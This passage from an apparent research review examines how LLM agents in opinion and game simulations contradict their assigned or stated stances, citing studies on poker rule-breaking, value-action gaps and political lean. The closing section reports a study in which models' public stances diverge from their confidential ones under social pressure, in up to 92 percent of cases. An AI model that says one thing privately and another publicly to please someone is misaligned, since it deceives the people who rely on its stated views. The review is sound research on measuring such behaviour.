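When the models stated their intended action on a labelled line, they almost always took that action. The much higher mismatch rates come from searching the reasoning for phrases. A model reasoning about a poker hand goes through several options, and the last one it mentions may not be the one it chose. For example, it might write that it should raise, then add that it should call against a more cautious opponent. If it then raises, the program wrongly counts a mismatch because it recorded "call".

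The comparison is cleanest for Flash-Lite. For Haiku, the margins of error suggest that the free-text figure is based on about 200 decisions and the other on roughly 2,000, so the two probably don't come from the same set of replies. DeepSeek's reasoning arrives in a separate field, so the phrase search had almost no text to search. DeepSeek's 1.4 percent therefore can't be compared with a free-text figure, and it covers only the 62 percent of replies that contained the labelled line.

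Political messages are at least as hard to classify with a phrase search, because persuasive writers often repeat the other side's case before answering it. A program that looked for the last party name in a message would often pick the opponent's. If a program can't parse the new stance in a reply and keeps the old one, but still saves the new reasons, it records a mismatch that may not have been in the reply.

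Piao and colleagues' simulation avoids the first problem because the agent reports its stance in a separate field, which works like Wang's labelled line. The poker results support that choice. But a clearly marked conclusion doesn't show whether the reasons lead to it, which is where Wang found more problems.

In another set of games, the model had to state its estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand as a share of the pot, a rule for comparing the two, and its decision. In one reply, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the price at 0.167. The rule it had just written was to raise if the chance of winning exceeded the price by more than 0.05, but it decided to call because the hand had only "marginal strength".

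With all the lines in place, Haiku broke its own stated rule in this way in 11.3 percent of decisions, and DeepSeek did so in 3.1 percent. Of Haiku's 218 such errors, 99.5 percent were on the cautious side. A measure that ignored direction would not have shown this pattern, the most regular feature of the errors, just as it would not have shown the drift of right-leaning agents towards the left.

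When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, the share of decisions that broke it fell from 13.9 to 6.8 percent in a side-by-side test, so the rate depends on the prompt as well as the model. Wang acknowledges that asking for labelled lines could itself change how a model decides. The same could happen in an opinion simulation if researchers asked agents to restate their stance before every message.

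A program can check the poker reasoning because it consists of two numbers and a rule. In opinion simulations, no such rule leads from 50 words about freedom and security to "moderate right", so a person or a model has to read the reasons and may misread them.

### Runs in which the stance cannot change

When an agent's label and message don't match in an ordinary simulation, it's often unclear which one is inaccurate. If the label is "right" but the message supports the left, the message may be a slip, or the agent may have been moving left for some time while its label stayed the same. This is easier to tell in a run with fixed stances, because the researcher knows which side each message should support.

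Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, used fixed stances for a different purpose. They placed 100 agents on a social network for 15 rounds and gave each a stance from −2 to +2. The agents could post, repost, reply or stay silent. Because their stances could not change, any clustering had to come from whom the agents chose to interact with, so Ye and colleagues limit their conclusions to the pattern of interaction.

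A researcher could use a run with fixed stances as a control for self-inconsistency by applying the direct method to its messages. The indirect method doesn't work here because the labels can't change, so the self-inconsistency rate is zero even when messages support the wrong side. If, for example, 4 percent of messages supported the wrong side with fixed stances and 9 percent did so in an otherwise identical run with free stances, the extra 5 percentage points would be related to the stance updates.

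Fixing an agent's label can, however, make successful persuasion look like a mismatch. A right-wing agent that reads several good left-wing arguments may begin to write as if persuaded, but its label can't change as it could in an ordinary run. It makes sense to start with agents that receive no messages, then add messages from their own side, and only then messages from the other side. Errors in the first condition can't come from the conversation. Any increase in the second shows the effect of discussion among agents who agree, while the third mixes errors with persuasion.

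The prompts in the fixed and free runs also have to match closely. In Piao and colleagues' simulation, the agent chooses a new stance and then immediately writes its reasons. For the fixed run, the program would have to give the agent its permanent stance and ask only for reasons, which is a slightly different task. If the program instead let the agent choose as usual and then restored the old label, the reasons would still defend the stance the agent had just picked.

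Ye and colleagues' results suggest that even small differences of this kind can matter. They described the same personas either in bullet points or in prose. With GPT-5.2, agents in matching runs chose the same type of action 99.7 percent of the time, but the same target for a reply or repost only 55.1 percent of the time. By the last round, interactions in the prose version were also noticeably less concentrated among agents with similar stances. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash showed no statistically significant difference on that measure. Ye and colleagues ran each version 30 times with matching random seeds, which would be a sensible precaution when comparing fixed and free stances too.

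Fixing the labels doesn't make the texts match them. Clustering measures use the recorded stances, so if an agent recorded as right-wing posts a left-wing message and an agent recorded as left-wing replies with approval, the exchange counts as contact between opponents.

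## How common is it across models and tasks?

Researchers have found mismatches between a model's stated opinion and its later output in small open models and large commercial ones, at rates from about one case in seven to more than half. Much of that variation arises because the studies counted different things. Some compared a stated opinion with a text the model wrote, which is the kind of mismatch seen in Piao and colleagues' simulation. Others compared it with a choice between described actions, or compared answers to several wordings of one question. A model can give the same answer to every wording and still write a message supporting the other side, so averaging these rates would be meaningless.

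### Agents told which side they are on

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, had models stand in for 1,186 real X users who discussed the 2024 American presidential election. A classifier labelled at least 50 of each user's tweets as pro-Republican (+1), pro-Democratic (−1) or neutral (0). The user's leaning was the average of these labels, with scores above 0.25 counted as Republican and scores below −0.25 as Democratic. In one version, the model's prompt contained only this leaning, an explanation of the scale and a thread to answer. The same classifier then labelled the model's reply and the real user's reply to the same tweet.

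The six models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3, two sizes of Mistral, and DeepSeek V2 and V3, so none is newer than early 2025. Most of them wrote replies across the political spectrum whichever side the prompt named. DeepSeek agents with a Republican leaning wrote a pro-Republican reply about 45 percent of the time. The other 55 percent includes neutral replies. The classifier treats a message as neutral unless it openly backs a party or its candidates, so a complaint about grocery prices would be neutral even from a committed Republican.

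The scale in the prompt may also have led to some neutral replies. An agent with a leaning of 0.3 counts as Republican in the results, but in its prompt, values near 0 mean neutral and values close to 1 mean right-leaning, so a neutral reply from that agent is hardly a mistake.

To compare agents with people, Nudo and colleagues score each reply as

1 − |*C* − *s*| / 2,

where *C* is the user's camp (−1, 0 or +1) and *s* is the label of the reply, and then average the scores. A Republican agent gets 1 for a pro-Republican reply, 0.5 for a neutral one and 0 for a pro-Democratic one. An agent that always stays neutral therefore scores the same as one that supports each party half the time. Neutral agents can't score below 0.5 whatever they write.

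On this measure, most models playing Republicans were less consistent than real Republicans. The larger Gemini and Mistral models were exceptions. Results for Democrats and neutral users varied more across models. Real users also write neutral replies, so the classifier's broad definition of "neutral" can't fully explain the Republican shortfall. But the real users had an advantage, because they were counted as Republicans based on earlier tweets that openly supported the party, whereas the agents were given only a number.

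A second version of the prompt replaced the user's leaning with the user's names, profile text and 30 old tweets. When DeepSeek imitated Republicans, its replies matched the user's camp 95 percent of the time. But when it imitated neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71 to 13 percent. Its agents also used some campaign hashtags, such as #MAGA, up to 15 times as often as real users did. The extra context made agents match the user's camp much more often, but also made them more partisan than the people they were imitating. Piao and colleagues' agents, which start with one phrase and no biography, are closer to the first version.

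He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, tested how well agents take on a stance from a real Reddit user's profile. A language model labelled the stance in the agents' posts as in favour, against or "not inferrable". The agents reached a macro-F1 of 0.68, compared with 0.39 for a baseline.

F1 combines precision and recall. For the stance "against", precision is the share of posts the labeller read as "against" that came from agents with that stance, and recall is the share of posts by "against" agents that the labeller read that way. With precision *P* and recall *R*, F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), and macro-F1 is the unweighted average over the three stances. Macro-F1 isn't the percentage of posts that match their profiles, but if precision and recall were both 0.68 for every stance, about a third of the posts would read as a different stance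 from the one in the profile.

He and colleagues conclude that the agents adopt their stances accurately. The score of 0.68 is far better than the baseline, but their conclusion seems generous if a simulation needs every agent to argue for its own side. Some of the misses may be harmless, because the profile records how much the real user's stance had varied, and a post that departs from the stance could still fit the profile. The labeller also makes mistakes. The five models they tried as labellers matched the dataset's own labels on 81 to 96 percent of posts. The section that describes the test doesn't name the model that wrote the posts, so we can't tie the score to a model generation.

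### Conversations between agents that disagree

Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested whether the preferences agents reported predicted how their conversations would go. Each agent had a demographic profile and rated its agreement with a statement, such as "Immigration is a benefit to our country", from 1 to 5. It also answered nine yes-or-no questions about how easily others sway it. The researchers then paired the agents for a conversation and had a judge model score how much they agreed at the end, also from 1 to 5. They tested seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and Olmo families, all from 2024 or earlier.

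All seven models passed the most basic test, which was that two agents should agree less the further apart their preferences are. But outright disagreement was rare. In the detailed runs with Qwen2.5-7B, pairs with opposite preferences (1 and 5) still had an average agreement score of about 3.6, and fewer than 1 percent of all conversations scored below 3.

Mooney and colleagues put the expected score for opposite pairs at 1.8 by assuming that opponents should disagree as strongly as like-minded agents agree. In their data, 37 percent of like-minded pairs agreed completely, so they expected 37 percent of opposite pairs to disagree completely. Real people may not behave so symmetrically, since strangers often stay polite. This makes the 1.8 only a rough guide, but the near absence of scores below 3 doesn't depend on it.

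Persuasion is unlikely to explain most of the agreement. If the agents had persuaded one another, their agreement would not be a mismatch. But then agents that had described themselves as easily swayed should have ended up agreeing more. Among pairs with opposite preferences, only 6 of 28 combinations of openness scores led to more agreement than pairs in which both agents had described themselves as immovable.

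Two agents that both strongly disliked something also agreed less than two that both strongly liked it, by 0.62 points on average. The pairs that shared a dislike agreed about as much as pairs with preferences of 2 and 5. Agreement differed between shared dislike and shared enthusiasm in all seven models. In a simulation, opponents of a policy could therefore look less united than its supporters even if both groups held their views equally firmly.

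The lack of disagreement persisted when the prompt gave agents a political identity, such as "You are a liberal Democrat". The untrained models in *DEBATE* also tended towards agreement, as their opinions converged more than people's did.

### The same model choosing a stance and writing a reply

A model can also contradict itself when nobody has assigned it a stance. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians from the ruling and opposition camps of 23 countries. For each post, a model answered five differently worded multiple-choice questions about whether it supported or opposed the post's position, or was neutral or unsure. In separate prompts, it wrote a reply to the politician and a comment to share with the post. A judge model, Gemma 3 27B, then classified the two texts. The temperature was zero throughout, so random sampling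 can't have caused the differences.

Osman and colleagues compared the choices and texts of one 2025 model, Gemma 3 12B. They started with 2,000 posts and kept the 1,460 on which at least four of the five choices agreed. The written reply expressed the chosen stance in 59.8 percent of these cases, and the comment did so in 55.4 percent. The choice, reply and comment all matched in 48.9 percent.

The article then gives a second, higher figure for agreement between the choice and the comment, 75.8 percent. This figure most likely belongs to the reply and the comment, the one pair otherwise missing. If so, the two written texts agreed with each other but not with the choice on 393 posts, or 27 percent. The model's written stance would then be fairly stable and often different from the one it picks from a list. That would be a problem for simulations that take their statistics from the choice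 and their conversation from the text.

Some of the mismatches are the judge's errors. People checked 35 cases from seven models and found that the judge had misread four of the replies and seven of the comments. If the judge misread Gemma's replies at the same rate, about 11 percent, and every misreading created a false mismatch, Gemma's choice and reply would still differ on roughly 29 percent of posts. The check was small, so this is only an approximate lower limit.

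Many of the differences also seem mild. A neutral choice followed by a mildly supportive reply, for example, is a much smaller mismatch than a Republican praising the Democrats. Two annotators assessed 90 answers from 30 cases in which the methods disagreed. They found weak or hedged agreement or disagreement in 22 answers, and only three wrong labels from the judge. The model refused to take a stance five times, always in the multiple-choice questions. In ten answers, it responded to a side issue instead of the post's main claim.

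Wording alone also changed many answers to the five multiple-choice questions. The Llama models' answers agreed on 37 percent of posts at 1 billion parameters and 62 percent at 8 billion. But larger models weren't reliably more consistent. Gemma 3's agreement was highest at 4 billion parameters, at 64 percent, and fell to 50 percent at 12 billion. Qwen2.5's fell from 71 percent at 7 billion to 55 percent at 14 billion. When Osman and colleagues left out neutral and unsure answers, the figure for the 12-billion Gemma rose to 68 percent, so much of its inconsistency came from switching between having a view and not having one. These percentages measure only whether a model's choice stays the same when the question is reworded, and don't involve its replies.

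### Stated opinions and chosen actions

The Words and Deeds Consistency Test, from *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), contains 1,225 pairs of questions, mostly about opinions and values. The first question in each pair asks for an opinion, and the second asks for a decision in a situation where that opinion applies. For example, one question asks whether children should learn to compete or to co-operate, and its partner describes a summer camp counsellor choosing between an obstacle course for individuals and a team challenge. The "deed" is still a multiple-choice answer, so the model doesn't have to write an argument or carry out an action.

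The score is the proportion of pairs in which the two answers match, and random answers would score 0.50. The 12 models, from the generation of GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, scored between 0.49 and 0.76, with GPT-4 Turbo the highest. Even the top score is modest, because a model would also score 0.76 if it matched its answers on 52 percent of the pairs and answered the rest at random. On the items about opinions, which are the closest to political stances, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.74 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.76.

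Xu and colleagues also trained models to reverse their original answers to only one kind of question, either those asking for a direct opinion or those asking for a decision. The questions were about opinions and personal values and had no correct answer. The trained answers changed much more than the untrained ones, and a substantial share of the untrained answers moved in the wrong direction. For example, a model that had learned to recommend competition might switch from the obstacle course to the team challenge at the camp.

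They conclude that models use separate knowledge for the two kinds of answer. The experiment shows that what a model learns about one kind of question often doesn't carry over to the other, though it can't show where the model keeps its knowledge. Training an agent to report the right stance may therefore not make it act on that stance.

Two other methods had mixed results. In one, the model explained the belief behind its choice before answering. In the other, the researchers trained the model on each question along with newly generated situations that matched the question. For comparison, they also trained models on the original questions repeated four times.

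| Model | Direct answer | Explains its belief first | Trained on repeated questions | Trained with matching situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.79 | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.70 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

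The explanation helped the three stronger models slightly and made the other two a little worse. Xu and colleagues observed that a model could justify its decision with a sensible reason that didn't fit the opinion it had stated. Training with matching situations helped all three models that received it, and Mistral improved the most.

They also claim that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant makes the inconsistency worse, based on a score that compares the probabilities a model gives to the options. Raw models tend to have no strong preference between two options, so their probabilities look alike in both questions even when their final choices differ. Their matching score doesn't show the inconsistency getting worse, since it rose in three of the five model pairs they compared and fell in two.

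*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) introduces a larger test, ValueActionLens. It combines 56 human values, such as loyalty and social power, with 12 countries and 11 topics, which makes 7,392 cases. In each case, the model states whether it agrees with the value in that setting. In a separate prompt, it chooses between an action that expresses the value and one that rejects it. The researchers averaged the answers over eight versions of each prompt, which removes much of the effect of wording.

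An F1 score for the answer "disagree" measures agreement. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.564, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored lowest, at 0.179. The models actually contradict themselves much less often than these low scores might suggest.

| Model | Endorses the value, chooses against it | Rejects the value, chooses for it | Mismatches as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 626 | 427 | 14.3% |
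| Llama-3.3-70B | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 497 | 695 | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 789 | 413 | 16.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

The two results are compatible because the models agree with most of the values. If *a* is the number of cases in which both answers are "disagree" and *b* is the number of mismatches, then F1 = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b*). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, *b* is 1,421, and an F1 of 0.179 implies that *a* is about 155, assuming the score covers all cases at once. The remaining 5,800 or so cases, in which both answers are "agree", are also consistent but don't raise the score because they aren't in the formula.

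The plain match rates, 81 to 86 percent, overstate consistency for the same reason, since two answers that are nearly always "agree" will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this and, on the same assumption, is about 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The direction of the contradictions depends on the model. When Claude Sonnet 4, the newest of the seven models (2025), contradicted itself, it mostly endorsed a value and then chose against it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's contradictions were nearly always the opposite.

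Some of the mismatches are debatable. Shen and colleagues give the example of a model that rejects "social power" at work but chooses to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold people to deadlines. Many people would call that ordinary management. A language model generated the actions, and people with the relevant cultural backgrounds rated 88 percent of a sample of 90 as correct. An error rate of 12 percent could account for a noticeable part of a mismatch rate of 14 to 19 percent.

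### Predictions, transfers and bets

*Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses a sum of money instead of a described action. In the Trust Game, a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The partner receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. The researchers asked a model which kinds of people would send more, for instance by having it rank age groups. The same model then played 50 personas, and the researchers compared its predicted ranking with the amounts the personas sent. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 27 billion, all from 2024.

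The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For each model, Mannekote and colleagues report the median over nine personal attributes. Explaining the game before asking for predictions about trust didn't raise the median, which fell from 0.80 to 0.40 for Gemma and stayed at about 0.50 for Llama 70B.

The researchers then put beliefs into the prompt for the game. These were the model's own predictions in one condition, and altered versions that the researchers wanted the model to follow in two others.

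| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | Below 0.01 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Reminding each Llama model of its own beliefs made it much more consistent, but Gemma's consistency disappeared when it got the same reminder. When the researchers imposed altered beliefs, no model followed them well. This could matter for opinion simulations, where the program often imposes a stance on an agent by assigning it at random. The similarity is limited, because the beliefs in the Trust Game are about how groups of people behave, not the agent's own opinions.

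The correlations are also unstable because some attributes have only a few levels. With two levels, such as citizen and non-citizen, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. Small changes in the average transfer can therefore shift it by a large amount, which may be why Llama 8B followed the heavily altered beliefs better than the slightly altered ones.

In a longer version of the game, the models predicted their own transfers up to six rounds ahead against a partner with a fixed strategy. Their errors mostly grew with the number of rounds. The exception was Llama 8B, whose errors stayed level or fell slightly against two of the three partners.

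A betting market gives a clearer standard, because a belief about an outcome implies which side to bet on. If a model gives an event a 70 percent chance and the market price implies 50 percent, it should bet that the event will happen. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found that models from 2025 or earlier often failed to bet in the direction of their own beliefs. This happened even in models that were accurate, or whose stated probabilities were close to how often the events occurred. Xu and colleagues saw higher scores in stronger models, but these results suggest that a capable model can still act against its own estimate, as the poker players in Wang's experiment did when they broke rules they had just written.

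### Models released in 2026

None of these studies reports how often a named model released in 2026 writes a message against a stance a researcher assigned to it. Osman and colleagues included a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but compared choices with replies only for Gemma 3 12B.

The results for Luna show how often it held a stable view. A stance counted as stable only if at least two of the three methods (multiple choice, reply and comment) produced it and none produced the opposite. On 100 posts from Russia's ruling party, Luna consistently supported 4 and opposed 17. On 100 posts from the Russian opposition, it supported 42 and opposed 2. On the remaining 79 and 56 posts, it was either inconsistent or consistently neutral, though consistent neutrality was rare across the models. In some of the inconsistent cases, the multiple-choice answers disagreed with each other, so the number of posts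 on which Luna's replies contradicted its choices may be much lower than 79 and 56.

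## Why does the mismatch arise?

Piao and colleagues attribute self-inconsistency to the political bias of the underlying model. This bias explains the direction of the errors fairly well, since agents on the right made more of them and tended to shift left. It doesn't explain why a moderate-left agent would recommend neutrality to a friend who already agrees with it, or why an agent with an explicit stance makes errors at all. Other possible causes are the wording of the prompts, the order in which the model writes the stance and the reasons, the audience for a message, and the text already in the agent's record.

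### The model's default lean

A model's default lean is the political direction of its answers when nobody has assigned it a stance. Piao and colleagues' main evidence that it matters is a comparison of error rates between the two camps, which gave z = −8.27. The usual formula for such a test is

*z* = (*p_L* − *p_R*) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n_L* + 1/*n_R*)],

where *p_L* and *p_R* are the error rates on the left and right, *n_L* and *n_R* are the numbers of outputs, and *p* is the error rate for both camps together. A value this far from zero practically rules out chance, but it doesn't show how large the difference is. Error rates of 2 and 4 percent in 10,000 outputs per camp would give about the same z as rates of 10 and 30 percent in 550. The main text of the article gives the test result without the two rates.

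The simulated populations ended up with a larger left camp when run with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ChatGLM, but a larger right camp with Llama-3. Piao and colleagues left out Claude 3 because it answered only about 10 percent of the political prompts. Since the prompts favoured neither side, their wording alone can't account for the reversal, and something in the models must differ.

It is less certain whether that something is the default lean. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 41 models, some as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 46 policy questions from a large survey of American voters. They placed voters and models on one scale, using the weighted combination of answers that captures the most variation between respondents. Every model fell on the Democratic side. GPT-4o was further left than the average strong Democrat,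 and even the most conservative models were further left than the average woman in the survey.

Much of this lean seems to come from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Aldahoul and colleagues compared raw and assistant versions of three models on a scale where the average strong Democrat and strong Republican are about seven points apart. Each assistant version was further left than its raw version, by 2.4 to 3.4 points for Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points for Llama 3.1 70B. *The political preferences of LLMs* (Rozado, 2024) had found a similar lean in most of 24 conversational models, but the raw models in that study answered too incoherently to show where the lean came from.

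The assistant version of Llama 3.1 gave survey answers close to those of the average strong Democrat, yet Piao and colleagues' Llama-3 population moved right. The researchers attribute the reversal to different political biases, citing earlier studies. The two Llama versions may differ, or a model's survey answers may be a poor guide to how its agents behave in conversation.

A model's political lean also depends on the role in the prompt. When Aldahoul and colleagues told models to vote as members of Congress, most looked more moderate. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models in that role but among the most liberal as an ordinary voter. Piao and colleagues use a third role, "someone who cares about" the issue, so neither result applies directly to their study. The lean also varies by topic. Most models were to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare and climate, but between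 the two parties' strong supporters on gun control.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assigned stance makes an agent 50 times as likely to write a message for its assigned side as for the other. Agents in both camps then write for the wrong side in about 2 percent of messages. If the model also has a lean that triples the odds of left-wing text, the error rate falls to 0.7 percent on the left and rises to 5.7 percent on the right. The lean creates the gap between the camps, but both would make some errors without it because the stance phrase doesn't completely rule out the other side.

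In one run on a non-political topic, the model's default view may have overridden the assigned stances. Piao and colleagues had agents discuss whether the Earth is flat, and after ten rounds all of them strongly opposed the idea. If the run began with the usual spread of stances, a tenth of the agents started as strong believers. Better arguments from the other agents could also have changed their stances, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of the default view.

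A short description of the user's politics can also outweigh a model's political lean. Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, had 21 models rate their agreement with 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. When the prompt didn't describe the user, 20 of the 21 leaned left. When it described a right-wing user, all moved right, and most crossed the midpoint. The initial lean is uncertain because, as Soares and colleagues acknowledge, the right-wing statements may have been harder to endorse. The size of the shift varied widely between models, and the number of parameters didn't explain it. Soares told La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, that the team suspects a combination of causes.

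In that experiment the user held the political views, whereas in a simulation the agent holds them. If models mainly adapt to the person they are talking to, a right-wing agent that hears from a right-wing friend should stay right-wing. Flattery therefore can't explain why such agents moved left in Piao and colleagues' paired experiment, unless the friend's message didn't fit a right-wing stance.

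### Prompts that suggest a change of mind

In the first prompt of Piao and colleagues' simulation, the agent is told to write a tweet "to persuade yourself" of a stance, but is never told that it already holds that stance. People rarely need to persuade themselves of something they already think, so the model could reasonably write as someone who is still undecided. If the program inserts the stance phrase unchanged, a neutral agent is told to "persuade yourself to do not have a tendency", which would confuse a human writer too. Both neutral agents whose supporting messages were published sided with the Democrats.

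A different problem is that the prompt for persuasive messages tells the model to persuade a friend to support the agent's perspective, even when the friend already does. In three of the four published errors at this step, the message first agrees with or appreciates the friend's view, then turns with a "but" or "however" towards common ground or neutrality. The model may have invented a small disagreement because the task required one. This is a guess based on four texts, but it would explain why agents on both sides recommended neutrality, which a lean to the left does not explain.

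The prompt for the opinion update includes the agent's stance and reasons, but its question, "Have you been persuaded to decide your tendency", implies that the agent has no tendency yet. The reply has no field for a yes or no, only a new choice among the five categories, and the prompt doesn't mention keeping the old one. A model that tends to agree with its input might treat the question as a hint that it has changed its mind. In the Brazilian experiment, "agree" and "strongly agree" were the most common answers even though every statement was paired with its opposite, but agreeing with a political statement isn't the same as accepting such a hint.

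Other simulations use different wording for the update. In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026), the prompt gives the agent's initial opinion as a percentage and ends with "Return your new opinion (0-100)". The word "new" also hints at a change, but the agent can change its opinion by a single point, whereas the smallest move on Piao and colleagues' scale is a whole category. The appendix to *Opinion Polarization* says that small changes to a prompt may influence the results. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), an opinion-change study based mainly on Gemini 1.5 Flash, lists sensitivity to wording among its limitations.

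Experiments with other prompts show that such differences can matter. When Hao and colleagues explicitly asked models to reconsider their answers to difficult science questions, the share of answers that changed nearly doubled. Ye and colleagues rewrote agents' personas from bullet points into prose, which changed whom the agents interacted with. Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the instruction in their voter survey, for example by asking the model to "imagine" rather than "pretend" that it is a voter. Across 33 models, agreement between answers to the original and reworded prompts had an average kappa of about 0.7.

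Aldahoul and colleagues describe their models' positions as essentially unaffected by the verb, which is fair for a model's overall position but less so for individual answers. If "support" and "oppose" are equally common, chance agreement is 50 percent, so a kappa of 0.7 means that the answers match 85 percent of the time and about one in seven changes. Little of this change is random, since repeating the same prompt at temperature zero gave a median kappa above 0.95. An opinion simulation records individual answers and carries them forward, so a change that disappears in a survey average can still alter an agent's record.

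Piao and colleagues varied the temperature, the network and the starting opinions, but report no test of the template's wording. Both sides receive the same template, so its wording can't create a gap between left and right by itself. Vague wording could widen an existing gap by weakening the stance's effect on the text. In the calculation with invented numbers, if vague wording makes on-stance text only 25 times as likely as off-stance text instead of 50, the error rate rises from 0.7 to 1.3 percent on the left and from 5.7 to 10.7 percent on the right.

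### Stance first or reasons first

Whichever field the model writes first becomes part of the text it continues when it writes the second. If *x* is the prompt, *s* the stance and *r* the reasons, the two orders work like this:

- Stance first: the software samples *s* from *P*(*s* | *x*), then *r* from *P*(*r* | *x*, *s*).
- Reasons first: it samples *r* from *P*(*r* | *x*), then *s* from *P*(*s* | *x*, *r*).

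In theory, a model could assign the same joint probability to an opinion and its reasons whichever it writes first. In practice, reversing the order changes the prompt and the text that each prediction continues, so the model may give different results.

Suppose a right-wing agent has read a conservative message, and the model gives "left" a 3 percent chance as the next stance. At temperature 1, the software will occasionally pick it. The model can't delete the word, and the most natural way to continue is to argue for the left. This may be what happened to the agent that moved all the way from right to left while repeating its friend's conservative values.

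If the agent wrote its reasons first, the accident would happen in the reasons. The agent might write "Democrats" where "Republicans" would fit, continue in that direction, and then choose a stance to match. The stance and the reasons would agree, but the agent would still have changed sides without cause. Writing the reasons first should help when the agent can work out a sensible answer from the messages, but do little when the reasons drift.

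The first field doesn't fully determine the second, either. In one published example, a right-leaning agent compared the two parties and preferred the Democrats, though its reply appears to have opened with the label "right".

If unlucky sampling caused most of the changes of stance, a lower temperature should make them much rarer. When Piao and colleagues reran the simulation at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5, agents changed their opinions only slightly less often at 0.5, and the difference was not statistically significant. But the count includes agents that had good reason to change, so it is weak evidence about changes made in error.

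Separate calls further weaken the link between an agent's opinion and its reasons, because the calls share only the text that the program passes between them, and the prompt for a persuasive message leaves out the stance. In the training experiment by Xu and colleagues, changing a model's opinions often failed to change its chosen actions, which also suggests that success at one task needn't carry over to another. The chance of an error also grows with the number of rounds. If each update had a 1 percent chance of going wrong, about a third of agents would have at least one bad update in 40 rounds (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33).

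Direct evidence on the effect of order comes from other tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which the order of answer and reasoning affected how often models made things up. The study's researchers proposed combining an answer-first prompt with a logic-first one. Piao and colleagues always put the stance first, so their results don't show how many errors the order causes.

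The order also affects how much a researcher can learn from the reasons. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Reasons written after the label may describe what influenced the model's choice, but they can also be plainly false, as in the update that attributed a rise in the agent's interest in the Liberals to a conservative message. Putting the reasoning first doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. The poker players, for example, broke their own written rules.

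Newer reasoning models complicate this because they write out their reasoning before their final answer. Even if "tendency" is the first field in the reply, the model may already have written several paragraphs about it. That could prevent some accidental labels. But Wang, Yu and colleagues report that this reasoning can contain false statements, and that reasoning models made more factual errors than other models in several studies. A researcher running an opinion simulation would need to compare the preliminary reasoning with both the stance and the reasons in the reply, since the model could depart from its stance in any of them.

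### Writing for an audience

An agent writes its supporting message to itself and its persuasive message to a friend, so it might soften the persuasive one to avoid a disagreement. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) describes excessive agreement as a common problem in simulations and notes that agents generally avoid intense conflict.

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, tested the effect of an audience. Two agents debated a yes-or-no decision for five rounds. The scenarios were the early submission of a manuscript, a promotion at a company and the endorsement of a bill. At each turn, an agent first gave an off-the-record answer, which the prompt described as confidential, and then a public answer, which the other agent could read. The program kept the confidential answers out of later prompts. In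 both channels, the agent had to give its stance before its free text, so the researchers could compare the two stances directly.

In some runs, the scenario gave one agent a reason to avoid disagreeing with the other, such as owing it a favour or depending on it for a future grant. The prompt never included an instruction to agree. The table shows how often that agent's public stance differed from its confidential one.

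| Model | No added pressure | Pressure from the past | Pressure from the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Grok 4 | 0.0% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| GLM-5 | 5.4% | 82.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.0% | 37.3% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 12.0% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 5.3% | 25.3% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
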